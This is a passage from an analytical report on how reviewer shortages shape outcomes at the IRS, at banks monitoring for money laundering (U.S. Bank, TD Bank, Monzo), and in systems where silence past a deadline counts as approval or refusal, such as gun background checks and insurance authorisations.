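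The 2025 IRS staff cuts allow a rough comparison of savings and lost revenue. The agency lost about 7,600 examination and collection staff. At the 2021 average of \$132,000 per examination post, those staff would have cost about \$1 billion a year, while audit revenue fell by \$3.5 billion. Neither figure exactly measures the marginal effect of the cuts, since some of the staff who left were collectors and much of the revenue came from older audits. The comparison still supports KBIA's conclusion that the lost revenue outweighed the savings. The Spokesman-Review reports that the Yale Budget Lab forecast a net loss of \$159 billion over ten years from about 18,000 layoffs.

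The best evidence against auditing more partnerships comes from the 82 that the IRS selected with its model, which were supposed to be among the most promising cases in the country. By the end of 2025, the IRS had closed 36 of these cases, and 33 of them (92%) had ended with no change to the return. The no-change rate for all partnership audits was 47% for tax year 2021.

A return of \$20 per dollar could still be right if a few audits bring in very large sums. At most three of the 36 closed cases led to an adjustment. If audits succeeded that rarely and all cost the same, each successful audit would have to bring in at least 240 times its cost on average. That is a lot to expect, even though the study also found that the average adjustment was eight times as large in complex partnership audits as in large corporate ones.

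But the first cases to close aren't a fair sample. An examiner who finds nothing can finish quickly, while one who finds a problem may have to trace it through several layers of partners. Another 43 audits were still in progress and could change the results considerably.

Staff cuts may also have affected the outcomes. Kiplinger's *Fewer Agents, Fewer Audits* reports that, according to tax advisers, the IRS was ending audits early. One adviser received a message that the IRS was closing a case as "no change" because of resource constraints. There is no evidence that this happened to any of the 33 partnerships. If it is common, though, a rising no-change rate could reflect a lack of examiners as well as poor selection. TIGTA treated the results as preliminary and concluded that the IRS might need to refine its models.

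The large-partnership results leave it uncertain whether the next partnership audit would cover its cost. The case for auditing more high-income individuals is stronger, because the next audit would still be worthwhile even if the estimated return fell considerably.

### Which audits survive a shortage

A staff shortage can change the mix of audits as well as the number. An agency that chose audits by how much they bring in per hour of work would favor mailed audits only if they brought in more. In practice, the mix also depends on which staff leave, because revenue agents and tax examiners do different jobs. In early 2025, the IRS lost 31% of its revenue agents but only 10% of its tax examiners, largely because the cuts targeted recent hires, who included many of the agents.

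Suppose an agency has 1,000 revenue agents who each finish 10 field audits a year, and 500 tax examiners who each finish 200 mailed audits (made-up figures). Together they do 110,000 audits a year. If 31% of the agents and 10% of the examiners leave, total audits fall by 12%, to 96,900, but field audits fall by 31%. Someone who looked only at the overall audit rate would miss most of the decline in audits of complex cases.

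Uncertainty about staffing probably has a similar effect. A manager who doesn't know how many staff will remain next year can start a mailed audit and expect to finish it, but an agent who opens a partnership audit might leave before it is done.

In 2025, mailed audits accounted for 29% of the extra tax that examiners proposed, up from 21% a year earlier. The amount proposed after mailed audits rose from \$6.0 billion to \$7.7 billion, while the total for all audits fell. The number of new audits of partnerships fell by 30%.

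Audits started on people with incomes above \$400,000 fell by 27%, slightly less than the 30% fall for individuals as a whole, and CBS News reports that the IRS started 17% more audits of large corporations, so this wasn't simply a move from rich taxpayers to poor ones. Mailed audits also cover more than credit claims. The cheapest audits also fell during an earlier shortage. TIGTA's *Trends in Compliance Activities Through Fiscal Year 2019* (2021) reports that the IRS examined about 81,000 fewer returns claiming the EITC in 2019 than in 2018.

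Staffing figures from before the 2022 expansion are also ambiguous. Between 2016 and 2021, examination staff fell by 20% in the small-business division and 11% in the large-business division, but rose by 3% in the division that audits credit claims. If the comparison starts in 2015 instead, all three lost about a fifth of their staff.

When money is short, it is easier to keep auditing low-income claimants than wealthy partners. Fixed rules select the claimants' returns, one letter can open an audit, and the staff who handle it cost less. An examiner can do many of these audits in the time that one partnership takes, even if the partnership has far more tax at stake. A target for the number of audits would therefore favour audits by mail, while a target for revenue might not.

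The IRS has sometimes set audit targets by risk or policy instead. In 2019, its commissioner ordered audits of every top-level partnership with a certain kind of land-conservation deduction, and in 2020 the Treasury told it to audit a set percentage of high-income taxpayers. Such orders can protect those audits from cuts, but with a fixed number of examiners, they also leave fewer hours for everything else.

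The IRS's audit target for large partnerships depended on having enough staff to meet it. With the full Inflation Reduction Act money, the IRS expected to audit 1% of them for tax year 2026, or about 4,700 partnerships. Their estimated risk did not change after the cuts, but managers told TIGTA that they would have to reassess their goals because they had fewer staff.

### Can better selection replace examiners?

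Frank Bisignano, the IRS's chief executive, told lawmakers in 2026 that the agency was using technology to target its audits more efficiently. A better model could help the same examiners recover more tax and spare some honest taxpayers an audit. The 92% no-change rate shows how much room there is for improvement, but it isn't a fair test of his claim because the IRS selected those partnerships before the cuts.

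One IRS official told the Government Accountability Office that the agency might not deploy a model for prioritising tax returns because the program might no longer have the staff to audit them. A lack of reviewers would then stop the IRS from even ranking the cases, although a good ranking is most useful when few cases can be reviewed. The research group that supports much of the IRS's AI work also lost 63 people who had worked on it.

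Fewer audits will make the models harder to improve. Officials told GAO that the IRS may not have enough audit results to train new models or to update old ones when tax law changes. Accounting Today reports that the IRS had trained some of its selection models on current returns rather than past audit results. TIGTA's *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025) recommends using those results to monitor and refine the models. The IRS could have obtained more results by auditing the 345 partnerships it left unexamined. Because it didn't, it can't tell whether an unexplained gap in a balance sheet is a good reason to suspect unpaid tax.

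## What happened at banks that had more alerts than investigators?

Unlike the IRS with its 345 partnerships, U.S. Bank, then the fifth largest bank in the United States, checked some of the cases that fell just below its review threshold. It did this for about five years and found that many were suspicious. The bank didn't hire enough people to review them all, and in 2012 it stopped checking them.

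### From a payment to a report

Banks must watch for customers who launder money or commit other financial crimes. In *transaction monitoring*, software examines payments and raises an *alert* on a customer whose activity matches a rule or gets a high score from a model. An investigator then reviews the account and either clears the alert or files a *suspicious activity report*. In this section, a deferral is an alert that goes to an investigator.

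Under the US Bank Secrecy Act, a bank must report transactions of \$5,000 or more if it has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime or can find no reasonable explanation for them. The bank sends these reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a part of the US Treasury that shares them with the police and other agencies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018) against U.S. Bank gives the deadline as 30 days after the bank first detects the activity, or 60 in some circumstances.

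The money has often moved by the time an investigator sees an alert. U.S. Bank's main model scored customers only once a month. If nobody reviews the activity, the payment stands by default and the authorities never hear of it. The reporting deadline runs from detection, so a bank that raises fewer alerts has fewer deadlines to meet.

### Five hundred alerts a month

U.S. Bank began using a monitoring program called SearchSpace in 2004. One part of it, the Security Blanket, scored how unusual each customer's transactions were and raised alerts on the customers with the highest totals. In 2005, the bank began adding Queries, rules for detecting particular suspicious patterns, and it eventually had 22.

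U.S. Bank set the number of customers it would review each month, rather than a score above which it would review everyone. A customer with a high score could go unreviewed if enough others scored higher that month. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank's parent company accepted as accurate, SearchSpace's vendor recommended this set-up. The bank reviewed up to 1,500 Security Blanket alerts a month in 2004 but only up to 500 by 2009, although it had grown. It also capped alerts from the six Queries that raised the most.

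For much of this time the bank had 25 to 30 investigators. It had 32 in 2012, when its assets exceeded \$340 billion. Other banks paid more and hired some of the investigators away. In notes from 2007 or earlier, an employee wrote that the number of Query alerts worked was "increasingly based solely on staffing levels", and called this a risk. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) concludes that the bank kept the caps because they let it employ fewer people.

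The bank did have a risk-based reason for cutting Security Blanket alerts. It usually wrote in its project memos that investigators should spend their time on Queries, which were more likely to find suspicious activity. A consultant's later estimate supports this. The consultant calculated that the bank would have filed 561 more reports between April 2006 and December 2008 if it had kept the monthly limit at 1,000 alerts instead of cutting it to 500. Investigators would have had to review up to 16,500 more alerts over those 33 months, or 29 alerts for each additional report. If an alert takes four hours to investigate at \$50 an hour (made-up figures), each of those reports would have cost about \$5,800, far more than finding suspicious activity through Queries.

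But the bank capped its busiest Queries too, and the meeting minutes don't record why. It also had a rule that no Query could raise a second alert on the same account within 90 days, even if the first had led to a report. For some Queries about wire transfers, staff chose which alerts to investigate without a written procedure. In June 2013, these Queries flagged more than 57,000 customers, some perhaps counted twice, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100.

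### Looking below the threshold

From 2007, the bank ran what it called below-threshold testing on several Queries. Each month, investigators reviewed a small sample of alerts that fell just below the threshold, much as DWP staff review some low-risk requests for advances.

In December 2009, the bank's anti-money-laundering officer told the chief compliance officer that 17 of the 47 alerts tested that year had led to a report. (His memo says this is 26%, but it is 36%.) With so few alerts, the true rate could have been anywhere from about a quarter to a half. By November 2011, the tests covered four Queries, and the average share of tested alerts that led to a report over the past year ranged from 30% to 80% across them. At 30%, with the same made-up costs, each additional report would have cost about \$670, so the caps made sense only if leaving a suspicious customer unreported did less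 than \$670 of harm.

The 2009 memo also warned that staff were "stretched dangerously thin". Since 2007, suspicious activity reports had risen by a projected 47% and enquiries from law enforcement by 123%, but staffing had risen by only 15.6%. The officer asked for a meeting about hiring, got no answer and wrote again in April 2010. Some months later, the bank hired two more investigators. In July 2010, employees proposed a system to track subpoenas and similar orders about customers, and they expected it to produce 340 alerts a month. The same officer wanted more investigators, but he too limited the work to what the existing staff could handle. He replied that the proposal was "not practical to take on UNTIL the staff is there to work them."

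In April 2012, the bank stopped the tests. The reason recorded in the minutes was that most of the suspicious customers found below the threshold would eventually rise above it and be reviewed anyway. The employee who came up with this explanation admitted that it was based on a small sample, in which fewer than half had done so. According to the Statement of Facts, the bank actually stopped because the tests kept finding suspicious activity that it lacked the staff to handle. The employee who wrote the minutes left this out, partly because the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), could ask to see them.

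The OCC's examiner had repeatedly warned bank officials against fitting the bank's monitoring to the size of its staff. The bank gave the OCC documents containing some monthly alert targets, but didn't disclose that staffing determined the targets, even when asked how it managed alerts. In 2013, new compliance officials prepared a presentation for the chief executive that described the alert caps as manipulation of the system's output. The former chief compliance officer, who still oversaw the programme, deleted the references to caps.

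One of those new officials had ordered an end to the limit on Security Blanket alerts soon after he arrived in July 2012. In February 2013, the bank replaced the limit with a fixed score, which staff chose because it would produce about 500 alerts a month. Monthly alerts then ranged from 380 to 610. The score looked like a risk-based threshold in the settings, and only the record of how staff chose it showed that it came from the old cap. The caps on Queries stayed until 2014.

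### The reports that came late

In June 2014, after questions from the OCC, the bank's chief risk officer brought in outside lawyers to investigate, and the bank began to fix its monitoring. A consultant reviewed 68 accounts that Queries had flagged in 2013 but that fell below the caps, and found no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them, or 38%. For Security Blanket alerts, the figure was 21 of 97.

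The bank later reviewed several six-month periods, which produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late reports covering more than \$700 million of suspicious transactions. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of the reports to suppressed alerts. Those reports covered more than \$318 million, or about \$208,000 each. Most of the others concerned Western Union transfers by people without an account at the bank, which the software hadn't monitored. The caps had been in place for at least five years, so the bank probably missed several times as many reports as it found.

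About 9% of the new alerts led to a report, a far lower share than in the earlier tests. Some drop was to be expected, because the tests had sampled alerts just below the caps on a few Queries, while this review went much further down the list and covered other kinds of activity.

In February 2018, the bank's parent company, U.S. Bancorp (2018), announced that it would pay \$613 million to settle the case. According to infonews.ca's *US Bank pays \$613 million over money laundering charges*, \$453 million of this went to the Treasury through federal prosecutors, \$75 million to the OCC, \$70 million to FinCEN and \$15 million to the Federal Reserve. FinCEN had set its penalty at \$185 million but counted money paid to the prosecutors towards it. Prosecutors also filed two criminal charges, which they agreed to drop after two years if the company complied with the agreement.

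The case also covered the bank's failure to report Scott Tucker, a customer who ran an illegal lending business through its accounts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*. Even so, the savings from the caps look small compared with the settlement. Doubling a team of 30 investigators for five years would have cost \$15 million, assuming \$100,000 a year for each investigator.

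FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, \$450,000. Two subordinates had told him that the caps made the monitoring inadequate, and he had received the memos about overstretched staff. FinCEN found that he didn't take sufficient action.

### Growth without enough review

U.S. Bank limited the number of alerts before they reached investigators, while TD Bank, the tenth largest US bank, let alerts queue up. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), TD Bank's assets grew much faster than its spending on anti-money-laundering work, which stayed roughly flat from 2017 to 2019. Two of the managers responsible listed keeping to a "flat cost paradigm" as an accomplishment in their annual self-assessments.

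By 2018, TD had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts, and it dealt with fewer than 60% of alerts within its own time limits. When a senior executive called the situation "really concerning" in 2019, the global head of anti-money-laundering suggested looking for ways to make investigations shorter and less rigorous. TD also brought in contractors, whose work some employees described as shoddy. It cleared the backlog only in 2020, after hiring more full-time staff and offering overtime.

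Clearing TD's backlog of alerts created a backlog of requests to close accounts. Investigators who worked through old alerts found more accounts they thought the bank should close, and closure requests rose by 62.5% in early 2019. Until about that summer, one person reviewed all requests for retail accounts. Between 2018 and 2021, customers waiting for closure received more than \$5 billion into their accounts. One brokerage firm, which the bank had identified as conducting over \$200 million in suspicious activity, kept its accounts for nine months after investigators asked to close them.

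A short queue of alerts also proved little about TD, because its software examined so few transactions. The International Compliance Association's *The high price of negligence* reports that between 2018 and 2024 the software skipped 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value, or \$18.3 trillion. Many of these were low-risk, but the software skipped more than eleven transactions for each one it examined. Even if the skipped transactions had raised alerts at a tenth of the rate of the examined ones, the total number of alerts would have more than doubled.

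The gap wasn't purely a matter of staffing. TD had trouble with its software for years, and ASIS International's *TD Bank Pled Guilty* quotes the Justice Department's finding that the bank added no new monitoring rules from at least 2014 until late 2022. Wider monitoring would have needed more investigators, though, and in 2022 TD had fewer anti-money-laundering staff than in 2020 while alerts continued to rise. The bank failed to report about \$1.5 billion of suspicious transactions, according to FinCEN. In October 2024, TD pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, among other charges, and the penalties from four agencies came to more than \$3.09 billion, as NYU Compliance & Enforcement reports. (TD admitted the facts in its plea agreements but neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's account.)

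Monzo, a British app-based bank, grew from 590,000 customers in February 2018 to 5.8 million four years later. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates it, found that the bank's checks didn't keep up. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025), Monzo opened accounts without asking customers enough about themselves, because it assumed monitoring would catch any problems later. Some customers gave London landmarks as their home addresses. Without knowing what a customer does for a living or plans to use the account for, an investigator can't easily tell whether a payment is unusual.

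Monzo also had constant backlogs in checking which customers were *politically exposed persons*, such as politicians, who may be more at risk of involvement in corruption. These customers could open accounts and move money while they waited, so Monzo lost no business because of the delay. In early 2020, an internal report found that the bank had taken on too many customers it knew too little about, and that this had created extra work in investigations, reports and account closures. If Monzo had asked customers a few more questions when they opened accounts, it could have saved hours of this work.

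| | U.S. Bank | TD Bank | Monzo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of failures | 2009–2014 | 2012–2024 | 2018–2022 |
| Growth | Assets above \$340 billion by 2012 | Assets grew much faster than compliance spending, 2017–2019 | 590,000 customers to 5.8 million in four years |
| Staff or budget | 25 to 32 investigators | Flat budget; fewer staff in 2022 than in 2020 | Inexperienced or poorly trained staff in key monitoring tasks |
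| Work not done | Fewer than 100 reviews for 57,000 customers with wire alerts in one month | 70,000 alerts in backlog; 92% of transactions unmonitored | Constant backlogs in checks on politically exposed persons |
| Main finding | Caps on alerts based on staffing | Too few resources and large gaps in monitoring | Checks on customers too weak for a fast-growing bank |
| Penalty | \$613 million | More than \$3.09 billion | £21.1 million |

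We can learn less about reviewer hours from Monzo's record than from the other two. The FCA mainly blamed mistaken assumptions and missing information, which extra investigators alone could not have fixed.

### Fewer new customers instead of more investigators

A regulator can order a bank to hire investigators, but training them takes time and alerts keep arriving. The regulator can also limit the bank's growth so that new cases arrive more slowly. In August 2020, the FCA stopped Monzo from opening accounts for high-risk customers. The restriction lasted until February 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Financial crime controls in the spotlight* (2025).

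Suppose a bank has a million customers, 1% of them trigger an alert each month, and its investigators can finish 9,000 alerts a month. The backlog then grows by 1,000 a month. If the bank gains 5% more customers every month, after a year it will have about 18,000 alerts a month and the backlog will be growing by 9,000. If it stops taking new customers, the backlog will still grow by 1,000 a month, because existing customers keep making payments, but the bank will have more time to hire investigators or improve its alert rules.

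Barring only high-risk customers is less drastic and can have much of the same effect. If they make up 5% of new customers but cause 40% of the alerts from new customers, turning them away prevents 40% of the growth in alerts. But the bank has to recognise them when they apply, and poor checks on applicants were the reason for Monzo's restriction. By June 2022, Monzo had opened 33,039 accounts in breach of the restriction, 26,325 of them for high-risk customers. The FCA also found that Monzo had skipped some of the new controls, or applied them to incorrect information, for another 167,444 accounts. Monzo estimated that this may have let in 34,262 high-risk customers.

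The OCC limited TD's total assets and could lower the limit if the bank took too long to comply (OCC, 2024). A cap on assets doesn't directly reduce alerts, because a customer with a small balance can still make many suspicious payments. The cap probably works mainly by making delay expensive for the bank.

A limit on growth does less harm at a bank than at a benefit agency, because people whom a bank turns away can usually try another. When California stopped taking unemployment claims for two weeks in 2020, applicants could not apply anywhere else.

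### Would more reviews have been worth it?

Banks have a reasonable case against reviewing everything. Most alerts lead to no report, and even in U.S. Bank's review of what it had missed, 91% of the new alerts led to none. Investigators spend hours on these alerts, and banks may freeze honest customers' accounts in the meantime. Reports are only suspicions, so many may never help the police. Regulators fined all three banks for missing suspicious or high-risk customers and none for bothering innocent ones. This gives banks the same incentive as the emergency doctors who admitted too many patients to avoid sending a sick one home.

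However, another review can be worthwhile even when the overall success rate is low. At U.S. Bank, at least three in ten of the alerts tested just below the caps deserved a report. If only one in a thousand had, the bank could have defended its thresholds and might have raised them.

A bank also pays the full cost of each review, while most of the harm from a missed crime falls on the criminals' victims. The cost of an error in Chow's rule, $L$, is therefore much smaller for the bank than for society, so a bank that considered only its own costs would set the threshold too high even with unlimited reviewers. Fines raise $L$ for a bank that expects to be caught.

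American and British rules let banks check some customers more closely than others. Under the US examination manual that applied to U.S. Bank, a bank's controls and resources were supposed to match its risks. In the UK, banks must make extra checks on high-risk customers, but under FCA guidance from 2017 they should treat a British politician with no other risk factors as lower-risk. The FCA applied the same principle in 2025 when it judged Monzo's controls against the nature, scale and complexity of its business.

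A bank may therefore decide that some alerts aren't worth an investigator's time. Under the American rules, it should test its thresholds, document why they suit its risks, and then employ enough people to investigate the remaining alerts. U.S. Bank could have justified moving investigators from the Security Blanket to Queries on these grounds, but not capping the Queries as well when its own tests showed what it was missing. FinCEN had already told banks that it considered caps based on staff numbers reckless.

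Cases like these can't show how common the practice is, because regulators publish detailed accounts only of banks where they found serious failures. Those accounts leave out banks that have enough investigators and banks that successfully hide their caps. Financial crime accounted for 75 of the FCA's 130 open enforcement cases in figures published in July 2025, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *AML update* (2025). The FCA says Monzo's fine was the tenth in four years for a bank's financial crime controls. But those cases cover many kinds of failure besides a lack of staff.

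There are some signs that U.S. Bank wasn't the only bank to cap alerts. FinCEN had taken public action against others for doing so before it fined LaFontaine. SearchSpace's vendor had also recommended a fixed number of alerts to U.S. Bank, and it probably gave other customers the same advice.

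## What happens to a case when the deadline passes without a review?

At U.S. Bank, a suspicious payment stood if nobody investigated it. Some organisations and legislatures decide in advance what happens to a case that nobody reviews, and that decision determines who bears the consequences when there are too few reviewers.

A case that passes its deadline without a review can have one of four default outcomes. One is approval, as when a patient may have a scan because the insurer didn't answer in time. The applicant then loses little from the backlog, and the risk falls on whoever the review was meant to protect.

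The request can also fail. Under the US Federal Tort Claims Act, people who say that a federal employee's negligence injured them must first claim from the agency responsible. If the agency hasn't decided after six months, they may treat its silence as a refusal and sue. Applicants bear the cost of this default, but it gives them a decision to challenge. (An organisation can likewise make refusal the default for risky actions that an AI agent proposes.)

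If the case stays on hold, the delay harms applicants for as long as it lasts. California suspended 1.4 million claims in December 2020 and kept the money while they were on hold.

The automated decision can also become final, whether or not it favours the applicant, and people outside the organisation may never learn that there was a deadline. The tax returns of the 345 partnerships that the IRS didn't audit became final in this way.

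A backlog puts pressure on an organisation to hire more reviewers when the organisation bears the cost. An insurer that must pay for every treatment it doesn't review in time has a good reason to employ enough staff, but an agency that keeps the money while an applicant waits has less reason to do so.

### Gun sales after three business days

A licensed gun dealer in the United States must request a background check before a sale. Software searches for records that would bar the buyer, and if it finds none, the sale can go ahead. If it finds a possible match, an examiner at the FBI or a state agency investigates. About 11% of checks in 2019 went to an examiner, according to *Promulgate a regulation requiring maintenance of all incomplete background check records* (2020), a paper by the gun control advocacy group Giffords.

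If the examiner hasn't finished the background check after three business days, the dealer may sell the gun anyway. Critics call this the "Charleston loophole" because the gunman who attacked a church in Charleston in 2015 obtained his weapon this way. The law doesn't require the sale. According to *Fast Facts* (2021) from NSSF, the gun industry's trade association, some dealers wait a week or 30 days, and some never sell without an answer. The dealer, who earns money from the sale, therefore decides whether to wait.

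In 2020 and 2021, 1,002,274 FBI gun background checks, or 4.2%, took longer than three business days. NBC News' *The FBI didn’t finish over 1 million gun background checks in time* reports that this was the highest share since at least 2014. The FBI eventually completed about a quarter of the late checks and found that 11,564 people had bought guns they weren't allowed to have.

That is about 4.6% of the late checks it completed. *Background Checks for Firearm Transfers, 2021* (Davis, Karberg and colleagues, 2025) puts the denial rate for all applications in 2021, including those that states checked, at 1.7%. The late cases were riskier than average, as expected when only possible matches go to an examiner. If prohibited buyers were as common among the unfinished checks as among the late ones that were completed, there were about 35,000 more of them. But a check often stays unfinished because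 a court or police record is missing, so the rate among those buyers could be quite different.

The surge in gun sales in 2020 made the delays worse. The FBI processed more than 12.76 million checks that year, compared with 8.6 million in an average year, according to figures Neavling cites from the news site FiveThirtyEight. Moms Demand Action's *Everytown FOIA confirms likely increase in gun purchases* uses FBI records that the campaign group Everytown obtained. It reports that twice as many checks were immediately delayed in March 2020 as in March 2019, and that 53% more checks than normal took over three days.

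The number of prohibited buyers grew faster than the number of checks. In 2019, the FBI asked federal agents to retrieve guns from 2,898 people who had failed a late check. Over the next two years, the average was about 5,800 people a year. Part of the trend began before the surge. The share of checks that the FBI never finished had been rising every year, from 2.1% in 2014 to about 3% in 2020 and 2021.

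The software kept sending possible matches to examiners no matter how many were already waiting. The examiner shortage was therefore visible in the number of checks that expired, but not in the deferral rate.

Gun-control and industry groups disagree about how many checks remain unresolved. NSSF, citing FBI data for 2019, says that the FBI eventually resolves all but 0.7% of delayed checks. That is hard to reconcile with NBC's figures for the next two years. If about 11% of checks were still delayed in that period, the figures imply that more than a quarter of delayed checks went unresolved. Giffords wants the FBI to keep incomplete checks on file until it reaches a decision, which would at least stop a second deadline from ending the search.

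Congress extended the deadline for some buyers in 2022. If a buyer is under 21 and the FBI needs to investigate a possible juvenile record, the dealer must wait up to 10 business days, as the Department of Justice explains. NRA-ILA (2024), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, objects that examiners must now query state and local agencies that aren't equipped to reply quickly, so no law-abiding buyer aged 18 to 20 gets an instant check. The federal government can't compel those agencies to take part. The best argument for having some deadline is that, without one, a buyer could lose a legal right because a local agency didn't reply.

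### Consent by silence

In the United Kingdom, a bank that suspects a customer's money comes from crime may commit an offence by moving it. The bank can protect itself by asking the National Crime Agency (NCA) for consent, which the agency calls requesting a defence against money laundering. The NCA has seven working days to reply. If the bank hears nothing in that time, it can move the money, according to the official commentary on the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*.

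If the NCA refuses in time, police have a second period of 31 days to seek a court order freezing the money. If they don't get one and no court extends the period, the bank may go ahead with the customer's transaction despite the refusal, just as it may if the NCA doesn't reply in time.

Most requests get an answer well before the deadline. The NCA received 57,666 in the year to March 2025, according to the Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026). CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the average decision time as 2.8 days. If that average includes requests decided by default because the NCA didn't reply, at most 40% of requests could have taken the full seven days, even if all the others were answered at once.

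In the previous year, the National Crime Agency refused 2,881 requests, or 5%, and expressly granted 10,419, or 18%, according to its *SARs Annual Report 2024* (2024). The published totals don't separate the rest into those the agency closed and those that went through because time ran out. The agency can close a request if it is vague or incomplete, or if the bank is slow to answer a question, as the law firm TLT notes in *Updated NCA SARs best practice guidance* (2025). Closing a request stops the countdown to the deadline and returns the work to the bank.

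When a missed deadline counts as consent, reviewers who need more time have a reason to refuse a request first. In the year to March 2023, the NCA refused 72 requests that it later granted. The following year it did so 906 times, nearly a third of all its refusals. The agency attributes the rise mainly to police using the 31 days after a refusal to investigate further.

The default also puts pressure on the government to keep deadlines from passing without a review, and the government has both reduced the number of requests and added staff. Requests peaked at about 105,000 in the year to March 2021. Financial Institutions News' *NCA publishes SARs report 2020-22* (2023) puts the next year's total at 83,000 and reports a significant increase in staff. In January 2023, the government raised from £250 to £1,000 the amount below which banks can operate an account without asking, and requests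 fell by 23% the following year. The limit rose again to £3,000 in July 2025, according to The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*, which also reports that a levy introduced in April 2023 paid for nearly 400 extra staff across law enforcement.

The NCA saw no marked effect from the higher limit on the amount of money it denied to suspected criminals, which suggests that small requests weren't worth much review. In the year to March 2025, it denied them a record £382.6 million, up 59% from the year before, on nearly the same number of requests. Extra investigators may have helped, but a few large cases can change this total a lot.

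Customers can do little to speed up the process. *Money laundering*, a summary of a Court of Appeal ruling, explains that courts should not intervene during the seven working days or the 31 days when a bank has frozen an account and asked for consent. But in an earlier case, which New Law Journal's *Proceeds of Crime* (2007) summarises, the court held that the NCA's predecessor couldn't withhold consent without a good reason and had to keep each refusal under review.

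### Unverified debts and late treatment decisions

When someone disputes a debt on her credit report, the US Fair Credit Reporting Act usually gives the credit bureau 30 days to investigate, or up to 45 if she sends more information during that time. The bureau asks the lender, which has the records, to confirm the debt. If the bureau can't verify the debt by the deadline, for example because the lender doesn't reply, it must delete the debt from her report.

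Some deleted debts will be real, and the next lender may then misjudge the borrower. But the bureau can restore an item if the original lender certifies that it is complete and accurate, so the mistake is easy to correct. The weak point is that a lender can meet the deadline with a check that only compares the disputed item with its own database, even if the error began there.

Health insurers face a similar deadline. Many require *prior authorisation*, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before giving a treatment. NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, says this is to check that the treatment is covered, necessary, safe and cost-effective. Insurers in North Dakota have had seven days to decide an ordinary request and 72 hours to decide an urgent one since January 2026, according to Becker's *State laws now in effect push insurers for quicker prior authorization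 responses*. If they miss the deadline, the request counts as approved.

Alaska's law has the same default, with a limit of 72 hours in most cases. Becker's says it took effect in January 2026, but InsuranceNewsNet's *Insurance authorization bill sponsored by Bjorkman, Ruffidge becomes law* says January 2027. Indiana's law, in Counsel Stack's *Automatic authorization for failure to comply with deadlines or requirements* (2026), goes further and approves the treatment if the insurer breaks any of the chapter's requirements, not just its deadlines.

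These rules give insurers a direct financial reason to hire reviewers. They also give insurers a reason to answer quickly and badly, because a refusal meets the deadline as well as an approval does, and a request for more information may too. Under HB 954, a Hawaii measure in NAIC's chart of state rules, a request is approved automatically after 48 hours unless the insurer decides it, asks for more information or tells the provider that it doubts the treatment is necessary. A provider who doesn't send the information within 24 hours has to start again. An insurer without enough reviewers could therefore ask for more documents whenever it was about to miss a deadline. NCA refusals show that reviewers do use this kind of workaround, though the agency had better reasons than saving money.

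### Reports that close themselves

Some defaults do not appear in any statute. A user reported an AI-generated explicit image on Instagram that resembled an Indian public figure. Nobody at Meta reviewed the report within 48 hours, so the system closed it. The user appealed, and the system closed the appeal too. The Oversight Board's *New Decision Addresses Meta’s Rules on Non-Consensual Deepfake Intimate Images* describes how the user then took the case to the Board, and how Meta decided that leaving the image up had been a mistake only after the Board selected the case.

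For the user, this default was a refusal without a reason. It also kept Meta's backlog short, because a closed report no longer counts as waiting. The delay also affected copies of the image. Meta keeps a bank of images that its software can recognise, but it added this one only after the Board asked about it. According to BOOM's *Oversight Board urges Meta to tweak AI generated explicit content policy*, Meta said it hadn't added the image earlier because there were no media reports about it. The Board pointed out that many victims aren't public figures, so the media won't report on them.

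The Board was also concerned that closing appeals about this kind of abuse after 48 hours "could have a significant impact on human rights". The case shows that an appeal is no safeguard if it too can be closed without review when the deadline passes, though one case can't show how many valid reports are closed unread.

### Which way should silence count?

| Rule | Time limit | If nobody decides | Can someone undo a mistake? | Who can speed up the review? |
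|---|---|---|---|---|
| US gun checks | 3 business days; up to 10 for some buyers under 21 | The dealer may sell | Agents can retrieve the gun, but not undo a shooting | The FBI, and the courts and police that hold records |
| UK consent requests | 7 working days, plus 31 days after a refusal | The bank may act | Only if police can trace the money | The NCA and police |
| US credit disputes | 30 to 45 days | The bureau deletes the item | Yes, if the lender certifies it | The lender and the bureau |
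| Treatment requests, North Dakota | 7 days; 72 hours if urgent | The patient may have the treatment | Not once the patient has had it | The insurer |
| Report of an image to Meta | 48 hours | The image stays up | Meta can remove it, but copies may remain | Meta |

One way to choose what happens after a missed deadline is to pick the outcome that is easier to correct later. This supports deleting the disputed item in credit disputes and holding gun sales for longer, since a buyer can still collect a gun next week. But the buyer can't make the FBI or a distant court work faster, and a hold without a time limit amounts to a refusal if the record never turns up.

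The cost of each kind of error matters as much. The formula for removing videos that nobody has reviewed applies here too. If 4.6% of late buyers are prohibited, refusing all of them does less harm than selling to all of them when

$$\frac{\text{harm of arming a prohibited buyer}}{\text{harm of refusing an eligible buyer}} > \frac{0.954}{0.046} \approx 21.$$

People who think a gun in the wrong hands is hundreds of times worse than a lost sale should prefer refusal, though those who regard each refusal as the denial of a constitutional right may not. The 11,564 includes only people who had already bought a gun, so the true share of prohibited buyers among the late cases is probably higher, which would lower the ratio needed to justify refusal.

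Treatment approvals are the easiest case because the insurer bears the consequences of a late decision and can also prevent one. Under the rule for Meta's reports, the consequences fall on the person in the image, who can't do anything about the queue.

### One backlog, four defaults

Suppose 1,000 flagged requests for a \$600 benefit reach their deadline on the same day, and 100 of them are fraudulent (all figures are made up). The software has provisionally refused 400, including 80 of the fraudulent ones, and approved the other 600. A review costs \$10 and is always correct. The last two columns give the average value of reviewing one of these requests in time, first for the agency's budget and then for the public, counting each wrong decision as a \$600 loss.

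| Default outcome | Fraudulent requests paid | Honest claimants refused | Value of a review to the agency | Value of a review to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granted | 100 | 0 | \$50 | \$50 |
| Refused | 0 | 900 | −\$550 | \$530 |
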